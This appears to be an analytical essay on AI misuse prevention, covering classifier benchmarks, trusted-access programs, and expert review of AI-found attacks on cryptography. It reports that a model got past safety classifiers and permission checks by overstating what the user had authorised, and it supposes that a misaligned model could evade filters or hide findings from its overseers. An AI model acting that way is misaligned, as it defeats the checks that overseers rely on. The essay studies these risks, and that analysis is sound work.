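|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (general) | 100% | 96.7% | 1.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (general) | 100% | 100% | 6.2% |
| NeMo (filter) | 100% | 93.3% | 18.9% |
| Lakera (filter) | 63.3% | 90.0% | 10.1% |
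| LangKit (filter) | 20.0% | 53.3% | 6.3% |
| Prompt Guard (filter) | 0% | 6.7% | 0.6% |
| LLM Guard (filter) | 0% | 0% | 0% |

All six general models scored higher overall than all five filters. The best filter, NeMo, itself ran on a general model, GPT-3.5. Some of the other filters seemed to react to the form of a jailbreak instead of the content. They flagged harmless questions in a suspicious format but missed a plain "How to create a bomb?" The comparison was somewhat unfair to LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, which specialize in detecting jailbreaks, but a company that relied on either one alone would still have been exposed to misuse.

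Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that misuse detection depends mainly on a model's general ability and recommended building filters on strong general models. They considered Anthropic's constitutional classifiers an example of this approach but could not test them because outsiders had no access. The results don't show how well Fable 5's classifiers work. The tests also date from early 2025 and covered only single requests, not the answers or longer conversations.

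General models did poorly in BELLS's "expert advice" category, where none flagged more than 30% of the harmful questions, while Lakera flagged 43.3%. *The bitter lesson of misuse detection*, the team's post about the study, notes that general models' results may reflect their developers' policies as well as the models' ability. A model may understand a question but apply a different standard of harm from the testers'. Written rules can settle such differences, so even a capable classifier benefits from them.

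The study also found that models often answered questions they had correctly identified as harmful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so up to 30% of the time, and Mistral Large did so more than half the time. Asking a model separately whether a request is harmful can therefore improve safety even when the judge has no more knowledge than the chatbot. The main objection is that running a large model as a judge on every request roughly doubles computing costs. Constitutional classifiers cost less because they are smaller models trained for the job, but they may also understand less.

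BELLS provides some evidence that preventing misuse requires scalable oversight, because it shows that a weak judge misses things that a more capable one catches. But people could recognize the harmful questions. GPT-4 sorted the prompts first, and then two AI safety experts reviewed the labels. Each category also had only about 30 harmful questions, so even a perfect score on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons is consistent with a miss rate of up to about 10%.

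### Recognizing a subject and judging its danger

Classifiers inherit the limits of human oversight much more when they have to judge harm than when they only have to recognize a subject. If the question is "Is this virology?", a biology student could check a sample of the classifier's decisions, and a model can write thousands of reliable training examples. The question "Is this virology harmful?" requires expertise at every stage. The people writing the rules have to know which details matter, the model generating the examples has to label each one correctly, and the testers need examples they are sure are harmful. If all of them overlook a hazard, the classifier will probably overlook it too, and the test won't reveal the mistake.

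Blocking the whole subject avoids this problem, because a request about an unrecognized virological hazard is still a request about virology, but it also blocks harmless requests. Suppose that 10,000 virology requests include ten harmful ones, two of which involve a hazard that no expert knows. A perfect subject classifier would block all ten, along with the 9,990 harmless requests. A harm classifier that catches 90% of the harmful requests about known hazards and flags 2% of everything else would block only about 200 harmless requests. On average, though, it would miss nearly three harmful ones, almost certainly including at least one about the unknown hazard.

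Better oversight would help the developer close the gap between these two classifiers. If a method could reliably identify dangerous virology that experts miss, the developer could allow the rest of the field. Scalable oversight is needed here mainly to make the model useful, because the developer can already get most of the safety by blocking the whole field. This weakens the claim that preventing misuse is a special case of scalable oversight, since a developer willing to give biologists a weaker model can do without judgments that only a superhuman grader could make.

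That option depends on the dangerous field being small and easy to recognize. Biology partly fits, since most users rarely ask about it and the August rewrite separated everyday questions from research. Hacking is harder, because programmers look for vulnerabilities every day, and the work is the same whether the goal is to fix them or exploit them. Anthropic was willing to block nearly all biology, but blocking nearly all programming would have made Fable 5 useless to many of its customers. If a model could turn knowledge from many ordinary subjects into a weapon, a subject classifier might have to block most of what people use the model for.

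Broad blocking also relies on the chatbot not working against the filter. While monitoring the internal use of Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found that in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorized. The model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursuing a goal of its own. These cases occurred inside the company, so they don't show that a customer could get weapons advice this way. But a model that tried harder to evade the filter might disguise biology as something else, and then even recognizing the subject would become an oversight problem.

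Professional biologists need the dual-use answers that the classifier blocks. Anthropic has begun to offer vetted researchers a version of the model with fewer restrictions, rather than relying on a more precise filter, so whether a question gets answered depends more on who is asking.

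## Mythos and other models reserved for vetted users

Under trusted access, a developer gives vetted users a model with some of its safeguards lifted. The developer doesn't have to decide whether each answer is dangerous, because it has already judged that the user is unlikely to misuse the answers. Checking who someone is and where they work takes no superhuman knowledge, so trusted access provides one of the better objections to the claim that preventing misuse is a special case of scalable oversight. The objection is strong when the danger comes from the user's intentions, but much weaker when nobody has noticed that an answer is dangerous.

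### One model under two names

Anthropic at first did not release its Mythos-class models to the public. In April 2026 it started Project Glasswing, which gave Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of organizations that secure critical software. Anthropic wanted them to find and fix vulnerabilities before attackers had similarly capable models. In June it added about 150 organizations in more than fifteen countries. Tolomia (2026), in *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, reported that the partners had already found more than 10,000 high or critical security flaws.

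When Anthropic announced the expansion, it wrote that a wider release would require safeguards that it had not yet built and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had built either. It was hard to make them both strong and precise. About a week later, the company released Fable 5, whose safeguards were strong but blocked many harmless requests. On the same day, it gave Glasswing partners Mythos 5, the same model with the cybersecurity safeguards lifted. Anthropic explained in a footnote that the two have separate names because of this difference.

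Anthropic lifts safeguards field by field. Its June plan for biologists removed the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the hacking safeguards. Outside the restricted fields, public users lose little. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3% on a benchmark of scientific research tasks and Fable 5.2 scored 74.6%, and the gap comes from tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervened.

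In August Anthropic added a way to use Mythos without prompting it directly. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is greatest when a user can steer the model directly, and much lower when the user can only receive a particular kind of output, such as a patch. Claude Security, a product for businesses, has Mythos scan the customer's own code and return a list of flaws with suggested fixes, which a person must approve. Because the customer can't ask Mythos to write an attack, this prevents most misuse without anyone grading the answers. A list of flaws would still help an attacker who submitted somebody else's code.

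### What applicants have to show

Mythos 5.2 was released in November 2026. By December, vetted users could apply for it through one program for cybersecurity and another for the life sciences. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company introduced in October.

| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | No default limit |
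| Red Team Access | Authorized test attacks, writing exploits | Organizations | 75 |
| Specialized Access | Authorized test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organizations | 25 |

An individual has to show a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organization gives its legal name, address and registration number and describes its security work. A firm that wants Red Team Access also needs outside evidence, such as a testing accreditation or a recent credit for reporting a vulnerability to the public register. A smaller firm without such evidence can offer a year-old business registration, public information about its services, two certified testers and a recent report or client reference. Anthropic prefers sources it can check independently and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It aims to decide on Defense Access in two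 days and Red Team Access in two weeks. It reviews every application for Specialized Access together with the US government.

Applicants also have to protect their accounts. For Red Team Access, an organization must use login methods that resist phishing, control the devices its staff use and run background checks. Anthropic relies partly on the organization's own attestation that it has taken these measures.

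An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* also gave reasons for turning organizations away, including the risks that someone will divert the model's abilities to other uses or that a government will compel access. Anthropic is more cautious about organizations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers.

Even the highest tier keeps some restrictions. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, election interference, denial-of-service attacks, physical damage and the mass destruction of data, as well as any request with a stated malicious intent. The biology safeguards also still apply to cybersecurity users.

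Anthropic has published less about how it vets biologists. In August it said it had enrolled the first participants, in partnership with the US government. In September, R&D World described the program as invitation-only and limited to selected US organizations. Applications had opened by the time of Mythos 5.2.

### How OpenAI's programs differ

OpenAI's cybersecurity program, Daybreak, has two tiers. Individuals and organizations can apply for Daybreak Blue, which covers defensive work such as analyzing malware and checking patches. Only organizations can apply for Daybreak Red, which covers authorized attacks and vulnerability research. Access to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialized model, requires additional approval.

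Anthropic offers the same models in every tier and varies the work they will help with, whereas OpenAI also varies the models. Blue users can get fewer refusals from OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol, but only Red users can get fewer refusals from the newer GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI therefore seems to ask for stronger evidence about the user when the model is more capable. Approved users also have to turn on the reduced refusals, so their other work stays under the standard safeguards.

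OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open to select institutions that already have a service agreement with the company. OpenAI reviews their biosafety and security controls and their intended work. It then allows more detailed answers in dual-use areas, but still blocks help with weapons and monitors for abuse. In the application, OpenAI also asks for a research purpose that fits the institution's mission. An administrator could check this without understanding the science, for example by questioning why a crop research institute wanted help with human viruses.

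### Judging a person instead of an answer

The argument for vetting is that the text of a request often lacks the information a grader needs. AppSec Santa (2026), a security blog, gave the example of a question about how attackers steal login tokens, which looks the same whether the user is writing an attack or a tool to detect one. The blog concluded that the developer also needs to check the user's identity.

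Vetting also does well on the four questions. Anthropic judges a person or an organization, usually once per application. A trained reviewer can compare a certificate with a public register, and a second reviewer can repeat the check. These checks don't get harder when the model knows more virology, although attackers may use AI to forge better evidence.

Vetting doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose that a share b of applicants is malicious, and that the developer admits a share m of the malicious ones and a share s of the honest ones. Then

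malicious share of admitted users = bm / (bm + (1 − b)s)

If one applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and the developer admits 5% of malicious applicants and 80% of honest ones, about one admitted user in 16,000 is malicious. That rate could be higher than among public users, since a model with fewer safeguards attracts people who want to misuse it. But even if only one public user in 100,000 is malicious, a service with 100 million users has 1,000 of them. A program with 10,000 vetted users would have fewer than one on average. Much of the benefit therefore comes from having few users, whom the developer can watch closely.

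### The export controls of June 2026

A dispute with the US government tested how well Anthropic could control access by identity. On June 12, three days after the launch, the government ordered the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered people inside and outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented.

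Nationality mattered because US rules can treat giving controlled technology to a foreigner as an export, even within the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check nationality as requests came in, so it shut off both models for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* points out that checking people at login would not have been enough. Many requests come from AI agents or other companies' software, and the person behind a request may have no Anthropic account.

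Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. On June 26 the government approved it for a set of US organizations that, according to Poireault, operate and defend critical infrastructure. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, put their number at over 100, including federal agencies. Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1, the day after the government lifted the controls. Officials seem to have been more comfortable with known organizations using a powerful model than with anonymous users using a restricted one.

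As conditions for lifting the controls, the government required Anthropic to look for security risks, cooperate on protocols for future models and report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. The Commerce Department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or the company broke its commitments. Anthropic also promised to give the government access to its most capable models and their safeguards before release.

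The episode showed that vetting is hard to extend to the public. Anthropic could keep a list of a few hundred vetted organizations, but it had released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, most of whom will still need the safeguarded version.

The dispute was also about how dangerous some answers were, which an identity check couldn't settle. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the company gave the same tasks to less capable models. Many of them found the same vulnerabilities, and every model the company tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. This was a sensible way to estimate uplift, and it didn't require anyone to know more than Fable 5. But it worked because weaker models could do the tasks. If they had all failed, the comparison would have shown that Fable 5 added something, but not how much harm it could do.

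Control over the list of approved users is also a form of power. Some European lawmakers called the American ability to cut off access a "kill switch", Sobhan reported, and OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Earlier in the year, the Defense Department had labeled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk" after the company refused to provide its models for surveillance or autonomous warfare. So the government that helps Anthropic vet its users is also a customer whose plans Anthropic has rejected. Vetting works well against weak outsiders, but a powerful government may be able to put itself on the list.

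### Insiders and stolen accounts

A vetted person can turn hostile later, or somebody can steal the account. If each of n accounts has a chance a of being stolen in a given year, and the thefts are independent, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

Suppose that 200 organizations each fill all 75 Red Team seats, for a total of 15,000 accounts, and that each account has a one in 10,000 chance of being stolen in a year. The chance of at least one theft that year is about 78%. With 25 seats per organization, it falls to about 39%. The limits on users therefore matter a good deal, as do the rules on logins and devices. If an organization exceeds its limit, Anthropic cuts off its Console access to the two higher tiers until it removes enough users.

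A stolen account does less lasting damage than stolen weights, because the developer can close the account. Vetted users are also accountable, because Anthropic knows who they are or who employs them, and can withdraw their access or report them to the authorities. The threat of prison will discourage most professionals from misusing the model, but it does little to deter someone willing to die in an attack. Punishment also comes too late if the first misuse is catastrophic.

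Fixing these weaknesses doesn't require superhuman knowledge. Banks and military laboratories also worry about dishonest staff and stolen passwords, and better security would help an AI developer much as it helps them. Insiders and thieves therefore make trusted access less safe, but they don't make it a scalable oversight problem.

### Honest users who don't see the danger

Vetting can't protect against a danger that an honest user fails to notice. This matters because vetted scientists get the models' most original work. At the launch, Anthropic reported that its scientists, in blind comparisons, preferred Mythos 5's ideas in molecular biology to those of Opus models about 80% of the time. An independent laboratory later found evidence for one of Mythos 5's ideas, a new mechanism for a protein in the bacterium *E. coli*. Anthropic also had outside laboratories test proteins that Mythos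 5.1 designed to bind to 12 targets. Nearly half of the designs worked, compared with the usual 10–15%.

These results are good news for medicine, but nobody yet knows everything a new protein might do. A scientist could receive a hazardous design from the model without recognizing the danger. The scientist wouldn't have misused the model, but might publish the design, and a reader who wants to cause harm might then see what it could do. Vetting was supposed to make it unnecessary to judge whether a design is hazardous, but somebody would still have to do so before publication.

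A vetted laboratory is better placed to make that judgment than a filter that has to decide within seconds. It has months to study the design, equipment to test it and usually biosafety staff. Trusted access therefore shifts part of the evaluation from the developer to the user's institution. But if the model's work is beyond any expert's understanding, the institution needs help from AI just as the developer would, so the claim about scalable oversight still holds for unrecognized hazards.

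### Reading the logs

Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch vetted users who misuse its models. By default, it keeps all requests to Mythos and the model's answers for 30 days. This lets it look for attacks spread over many requests. The company promised in June not to train models on this data, to log every time a person looks at it, and to delete it after 30 days in almost all cases.

In cybersecurity, a reviewer can often judge a case from ordinary facts, such as whether a bank had agreed to let a penetration tester attack its computers. In biology, the reviewer may need to understand the project nearly as well as the scientist does, because vaccine research and weapons research can share the same steps. Software can read the logs first and flag suspicious passages, but it misses the same things as the misuse classifiers. A 30-day limit may also be too short for biology, where a patient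 attacker could spread the work over a year.

Organizations that already had an exemption from data retention can use the cybersecurity program for internal work without Anthropic storing their data. Anthropic is also introducing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which keep the data on the customer's cloud systems, where automated monitoring checks it. By default, the customer does any human review. This protects the confidential records of hospitals and banks, but the person who reviews a suspicious conversation may be a colleague of the suspect or, at a very small firm, the suspect.

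Having fewer users helps here too, because a developer can have a specialist study the work of a few thousand people in some depth, which would be impossible for the whole public. This only helps if the specialist can understand the work.

### How long the head start lasts

Restrictions on Mythos don't bind anyone who uses another developer's model. Open-weight models are a particular problem because people can download them and run them on their own computers, where no company can check their identity or read their logs. The best of these models are some months behind the leading closed ones. In Anthropic's tests in June, one of the models that reproduced the Amazon findings was Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese series whose developer has usually published the weights. Those findings were minor, but later open-weight models will probably match more of what Mythos can do.

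Trusted access can still give defenders time. If open-weight models are L months behind, and defenders need r months to find a flaw, fix it and install the fix, they have about L − r months to spare. With a lag of eight months, a software company that needs three months has five to spare. A power company that needs a year to replace its equipment would be exposed for four months. Money can shorten r, and that is one purpose of the $35 million in credits that Anthropic set aside in August for securing open-source software, much of it maintained by volunteers.

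Anthropic doesn't reserve every ability for that long either. Fable 5 blocked searches for software vulnerabilities in June, but Fable 5.1 allowed them in September. Allowing them is reasonable if defenders have used the time well, but less so if most of the 10,000 flaws that Glasswing partners found are still unrepaired.

A head start helps defenders more in software than in biology. Once everyone has installed a patch, it stops that attack no matter which model the attacker uses. A new vaccine can take far longer to develop and distribute, and there may be nothing to vaccinate against until somebody has made the virus. But replacing a widely used encryption method can also take years, so a lead of a few months may not be enough for the kind of attacks on cryptography that AI systems found in 2026.

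## AI-found attacks on cryptography and who judged the danger

In 2026 Anthropic's models found new attacks on cryptography that researchers had designed to withstand quantum computers. The first, published in July, was on HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The second, published in November, was on the mathematics behind two US standards. No list of specific hazards could have included either attack, because nobody knew of them until a model found them. People still judged the danger before publication, but for the November attack a panel of cryptographers took up to two weeks and used AI models to help.

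### The attack on HAWK

A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message or runs a website. The signer has a secret key, and anyone who recovers it, or something equivalent, can forge signatures. A large enough quantum computer could break most of the signature schemes in use today, so NIST asked cryptographers in 2022 to propose replacements. One proposal, HAWK, was among the nine that reached the third round of expert review, after two rounds that took two years.

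HAWK relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. The public key describes a lattice in scrambled form, and an attacker who can undo the scrambling gets a working secret key. Two mathematicians, Daniël van Gent and Ludo Pulles, had already proved that knowing a certain kind of symmetry of the lattice would make the unscrambling much easier. They had no such symmetry for HAWK, but Claude Mythos Preview found one.

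Straznickas and Weis (2026), the Anthropic researchers who wrote up the attack, proved that an attacker can recover a HAWK-n key by solving a standard problem, finding the shortest vector, in lattices of dimension n/2 + 1. For HAWK-256 that means 129 dimensions. The cost of this problem grows exponentially with the dimension d. In the simplest model

cost = 2ᶜᵈ

for some constant c, so halving the dimension reduces the cost to its square root. The actual estimates, which The Hacker News, a security news site, collected from Anthropic's announcements, fell by somewhat less.

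| Version | Estimated cost before | Estimated cost after |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | 2⁶⁴ | 2³⁸ |
| HAWK-512 | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2¹⁰⁸ |
| HAWK-1024 | 2²⁸⁸ | 2¹⁸² |

HAWK-256 is a small version that the designers offered as a practice target for attackers. The computation needed to break it fell by a factor of 2²⁶, or about 67 million. Anthropic's program takes about three hours and 42 minutes to recover a key on a server with 96 processor cores. Before this reduction, the same server would have needed roughly 28,000 years, if each step took equally long. The two larger versions, which were meant for real use, are still impractical to attack.

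Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. Several copies of Claude worked in parallel. One dismissed the key idea as infeasible, but another found a way to use it. The person in charge knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly gave project-management advice, such as how to keep track of ideas.

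Anthropic sent the attack to HAWK's designers in June, gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners, and published it on July 28. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK from the competition the next day. Larger keys would have restored its security but made it uncompetitive. Ducas, one of the designers, said HAWK was less secure than hoped but not completely broken, according to Universiteit Leiden (2026). Van Gent thought in hindsight he and Pulles had been only one modest step away from the attack.

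Judging this attack took little special knowledge. Anthropic's program signs a message with the recovered key, and NIST's reference software then accepts or rejects the signature, so someone who knows nothing about lattices can run the test. The attack was also no threat to the public, since nobody had deployed HAWK.

### A result that took longer to check than to find

On the same day, Anthropic published a second result that was much harder to check. It concerned AES, the cipher that protects most encrypted data. AES-128 scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers often attack versions with fewer rounds to see how much safety margin the full cipher has. Mythos Preview made the best attack on a seven-round version 200 to 800 times faster. The attack still requires the encryptions of 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so nobody can carry it out.

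The researchers therefore couldn't test the whole attack. They ran it on a miniature cipher with a 24-bit key, measured parts of it on the real cipher, and checked the argument by hand. The model took about a week to find the attack, but two people needed nearly a month to become confident it was correct. The two were not cryptographers, so specialists would probably have been faster.

Scalable oversight methods usually depend on work being easier to check than to produce. That was true of the HAWK result but not of this one, even though both came from the same model and field. Anthropic expects human researchers to become the bottleneck in validating such work. Anthropic was much more confident about a later attack on a shortened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, because that attack runs in under an hour on a desktop computer.

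### The lattice results of November

On November 30 Anthropic published four papers on results that an internal research version of Claude had found. One describes an attack on the mathematics behind ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, a signature scheme. NIST had chosen both as standards meant to resist quantum computers. Both schemes use structured lattices, which are built from blocks that follow an algebraic pattern. The pattern makes them efficient but gives attackers something to exploit. The other three papers strengthen the case for the security of unstructured lattices, which are slower to use.

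The attack needs a quantum computer and runs in "quasi-polynomial" time. For a fixed number of blocks, the number of steps grows like

n^(c × log n)

where n is the size of a block and c is a constant. This grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2ⁿ, but an attack that grows slowly can still be hopelessly expensive at the sizes people use. The next table compares 2ⁿ with this formula for a made-up constant, c = 16, and logarithms to base 2.

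| Block size n | Exponential attack | Quasi-polynomial attack |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 2²⁵⁶ | 2¹⁰²⁴ |
| 1,024 | 2¹⁰²⁴ | 2¹⁶⁰⁰ |
| 4,096 | 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ | 2²³⁰⁴ |

In this example, the quasi-polynomial attack is far worse at a block size of 256 and far better at 4,096. ML-KEM and ML-DSA always use blocks of size 256 and become more secure by adding blocks, so they never reach the block sizes where the new attack is better. The attack is an important mathematical discovery about large blocks, but at present it is useless for breaking either standard.

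Anthropic had shared drafts with outside cryptographers and the US government on November 16. In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) reported that 21 cryptographers from universities and industry had formed the Cryptography Incident Review Group to assess such advances. Rumors spread before the papers came out, including false claims that a model had broken RSA, one of the main encryption methods.

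### Checking the proofs

Anthropic published its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a mathematical argument. The check doesn't require understanding why a proof works, and the same rules apply whether a student or a superhuman model wrote it. Lean can check a long proof that a human mathematician might need months to follow. This makes it close to ideal for checking whether a result is true.

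Lean checks the proof of a formal statement, but somebody still has to judge whether the statement means what the paper says. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a simple example. A line of code looks like Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solutions in positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. But the code also allows zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. An expert would usually notice this quickly, but other statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. About 38 of the 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October came with code that doesn't state the paper's main result.

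Martin (2026) reports in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* that, for the lattice papers, AI models compared the formal statements with the written ones. Anthropic therefore used AI feedback for the part of the checking that Lean couldn't do. People can repeat this comparison with much less work than checking the proofs would take.

### Judging the danger

Lean can't determine whether a correct result is dangerous. The danger depends on the resources the attack would need against real systems, how much others might improve it, and who uses those systems. The three main results of 2026 differed a good deal in the resources needed and in who uses the systems.

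| Target of the attack | Can anyone carry it out? | Does anyone rely on the target? |
|---|---|---|
| HAWK-256 | Yes, in a few hours | No |
| Seven-round AES | No | No, only on the full ten rounds |
| ML-KEM and ML-DSA | No | Yes, widely |

About 70% of the browser traffic reaching the internet company Cloudflare now uses ML-KEM, usually together with an older method. Spies can also record encrypted data today and decrypt it later, so an attack that becomes practical in ten years could still expose secrets sent now. Even a harmless result about ML-KEM therefore needs more careful study than a devastating result about HAWK.

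The panel published its findings on the same day as the papers. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack needs vastly more computation than the best earlier attacks, which are already far from practical. Even against the smallest versions of the two standards, and under assumptions that favor the attacker, it would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations. The panel also reported Anthropic's finding that the work provides no new way to attack any mainstream lattice system with ordinary computers.

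The panel was less certain about the future. It expected improvements soon but left open whether they would make the standards easier to break. Anthropic was more confident. It had tested the method and concluded that it could not become a real-world threat, though it trusted structured lattices somewhat less over the long run. A developer has an interest in its own discoveries being safe to publish, so outsiders who were free to be more cautious were useful.

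The HAWK attack gives a rough idea of how much the lattice attack would have to improve to become practical. For HAWK-1024, it reduced the exponent from 288 to 182, a little over a third. Five successive reductions of the same proportion would take the lattice attack from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to about 2¹⁰⁰, which is still impractical. The real starting point is higher than 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so even more improvement would be needed. But this calculation assumes that each improvement is about as large as the HAWK one, and a single new idea could reduce the exponent by more than all five combined. Nobody can prove that this won't happen, so judging the danger depends partly on the experience of people who have seen many attacks improve or fail to improve.

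In a statement on December 3, NIST (2026) said that it had assessed the results and "remains confident" in its standards. But it urged organizations to switch to them much faster, and called for a fresh look at existing projections because AI was producing more powerful analysis tools. Woollacott (2026) reported in *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also saw no threat to the new standards and advised organizations to keep to their existing schedules. The panel also gave practical advice, such as using the highest security level an application can support and combining schemes based on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't break everything. This advice makes sense even if the panel's forecast is wrong.

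### How AI models helped the panel

The panel mentions in a footnote that it used AI models to optimize the attack and estimate its cost. This is probably the clearest example so far of AI-assisted oversight of a hazard. A model had produced a potentially dangerous attack, and experts used other models to work out how dangerous it was.

To judge the danger, the panel had to optimize the attack, because the first version of an attack is rarely the most efficient and an enemy would use the most efficient one. If a developer had an AI grader do the same for every risky answer, the grader would routinely improve attacks, and the developer would have to guard its output as carefully as the original model's.

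Such a search can prove that an attack is dangerous but not that it is safe. If a model finds a version of the attack that needs little computation, people can check how much it needs and perhaps run it. If the model finds nothing, such a version may still exist. Capability tests have the same weakness. A misaligned model could also find such a version and keep it secret.

The margin here was so large that the helper's ability and honesty hardly mattered. To mislead the panel about a practical threat, a model would have had to keep experts who were studying the same algorithm from noticing an improvement from 2¹⁰⁰⁰ to something like 2¹⁰⁰. If the estimate had been just beyond what a government could afford, the verdict might have depended entirely on the helper. The panel didn't describe how much the models contributed, so the footnote shows that experts found AI useful for this work, but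 not that they needed it.

### What a filter would have had to judge

These cases support the claim that preventing misuse is a special case of scalable oversight if a misuse classifier has to make the same judgment as the panel in real time. The panel had up to two weeks and some of the world's leading specialists, but a classifier has only seconds and usually no one to consult.

The requests would have been little help to the filter. During the AES work, the researcher sent only a few substantive messages, including one that told the model not to look for "low hanging fruit" and to do proper research. These messages would have shown only that the researcher wanted a better attack on AES, which is a normal aim for an academic. Everything else was in the model's output, which came to about a billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). At three-quarters of a word per token and 250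 words a minute, a person would need around 50,000 hours to read it all. A reviewer could read only the final report, but judging it took two people nearly a month.

Specialist panels don't scale to that volume either. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October, according to Xena, and a single panel spending two weeks on each would need almost 28 years. Most of those papers have nothing to do with cryptography, and an expert could rule them out quickly, but a paper's relevance to cryptography isn't always obvious. CIRG mentions recent attacks on structured lattices that build on OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long computers must take to solve certain logic puzzles. These attacks run on ordinary computers and are only slightly faster than exponential-time attacks. Still, a reviewer looking for threats to encryption could easily have passed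 over a paper about logic puzzles.

A developer might avoid the problem by listing targets instead of attacks. It could tell a classifier to block attempts to break HAWK, AES and ML-KEM, even though nobody could have listed the symmetry in HAWK in advance. Anthropic and OpenAI are doing something like this. They said in a joint statement on December 5 that they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks on "widely used cryptography" (Anthropic, 2026). To write such a rule, a developer needs to know which cryptography people use, which is public, but not how a future attack will work.

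A list of targets works well against a user who names the target. But the attack on HAWK amounted to finding a symmetry of a lattice, which a user could request as a pure mathematics question. To prevent this, the developer would have to block a large part of number theory or judge which theorems could be used in attacks. Blocking cryptography would inconvenience few people. Blocking mathematics would do much more harm, including to the cryptographers who design replacements for broken schemes.

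### Control over publication

The case against the claim is that people judged the danger without a grader that knew more than the model. A developer that can hold back a research project's result doesn't have to judge every step. Anthropic kept the HAWK attack private for weeks and the lattice papers for at least two weeks while it consulted people who could assess them. Important results of this kind are also still rare enough for a panel to study one at a time.

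This worked because the people who made the discoveries wanted to handle them responsibly. A hostile user would not have sent the panel a draft. Anthropic reserves its Mythos models for vetted users, but anyone who gets a comparable model elsewhere can decide alone what to do with its results. A criminal group could easily afford the cost of about $100,000, and the person who directed the HAWK work didn't need to be a specialist.

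One company's restraint also can't stop another from making the same discovery. *AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* (2026) reports that a separate team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to attack HAWK with a different mathematical method. If that team had been hostile, Anthropic's careful disclosure would have helped mainly by warning HAWK's designers.

### Weaknesses in cryptography already in use

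Some unpublished discoveries may be more serious. On December 2 the NSA, the US agency for electronic spying and code-making, and two other government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA also told the operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to quantum-resistant methods (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

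*UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre said the next day that the discovery was new and valid, and "not in the same ballpark" as the lattice research. He would not name the algorithms. In their joint statement, Anthropic and OpenAI said they had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models, and had promptly told the US government. They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. NIST's post-quantum standards are not affected.

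Both companies now plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, instead of several years later. That change is expensive, so it is better evidence that they take the weaknesses seriously than any official statement.

Here too, people judged a hazard that a model had found, but outsiders can't tell how they judged it or how well. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) argued that the government should brief cryptographers and let them talk, and that NIST should speak for the government instead of the NSA. One good reason for secrecy is that even the name of a weak algorithm would tell attackers where to look. But the NSA also breaks foreign codes, so even if it can judge the danger well, it may have an interest in how long a weakness stays secret.

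### Why biology would be harder

Cryptography is unusually well suited to this kind of judgment. Designers publish weakened versions of their schemes for others to attack, and breaking one harms nobody. Researchers can quantify the computation an attack needs and compare it with what computers can do. If a scheme fails, its designers can withdraw it, as HAWK's designers did within a day, although replacing one that is already in use takes years.

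Biology has no proof checker, so if a model proposes a change to make a virus spread more easily, no program can confirm from first principles that it would work, and testing it by experiment would be too dangerous. Virologists also have no equivalent of an estimate that an attack needs 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations, which is so far from feasible that moderate errors in the estimate don't matter.

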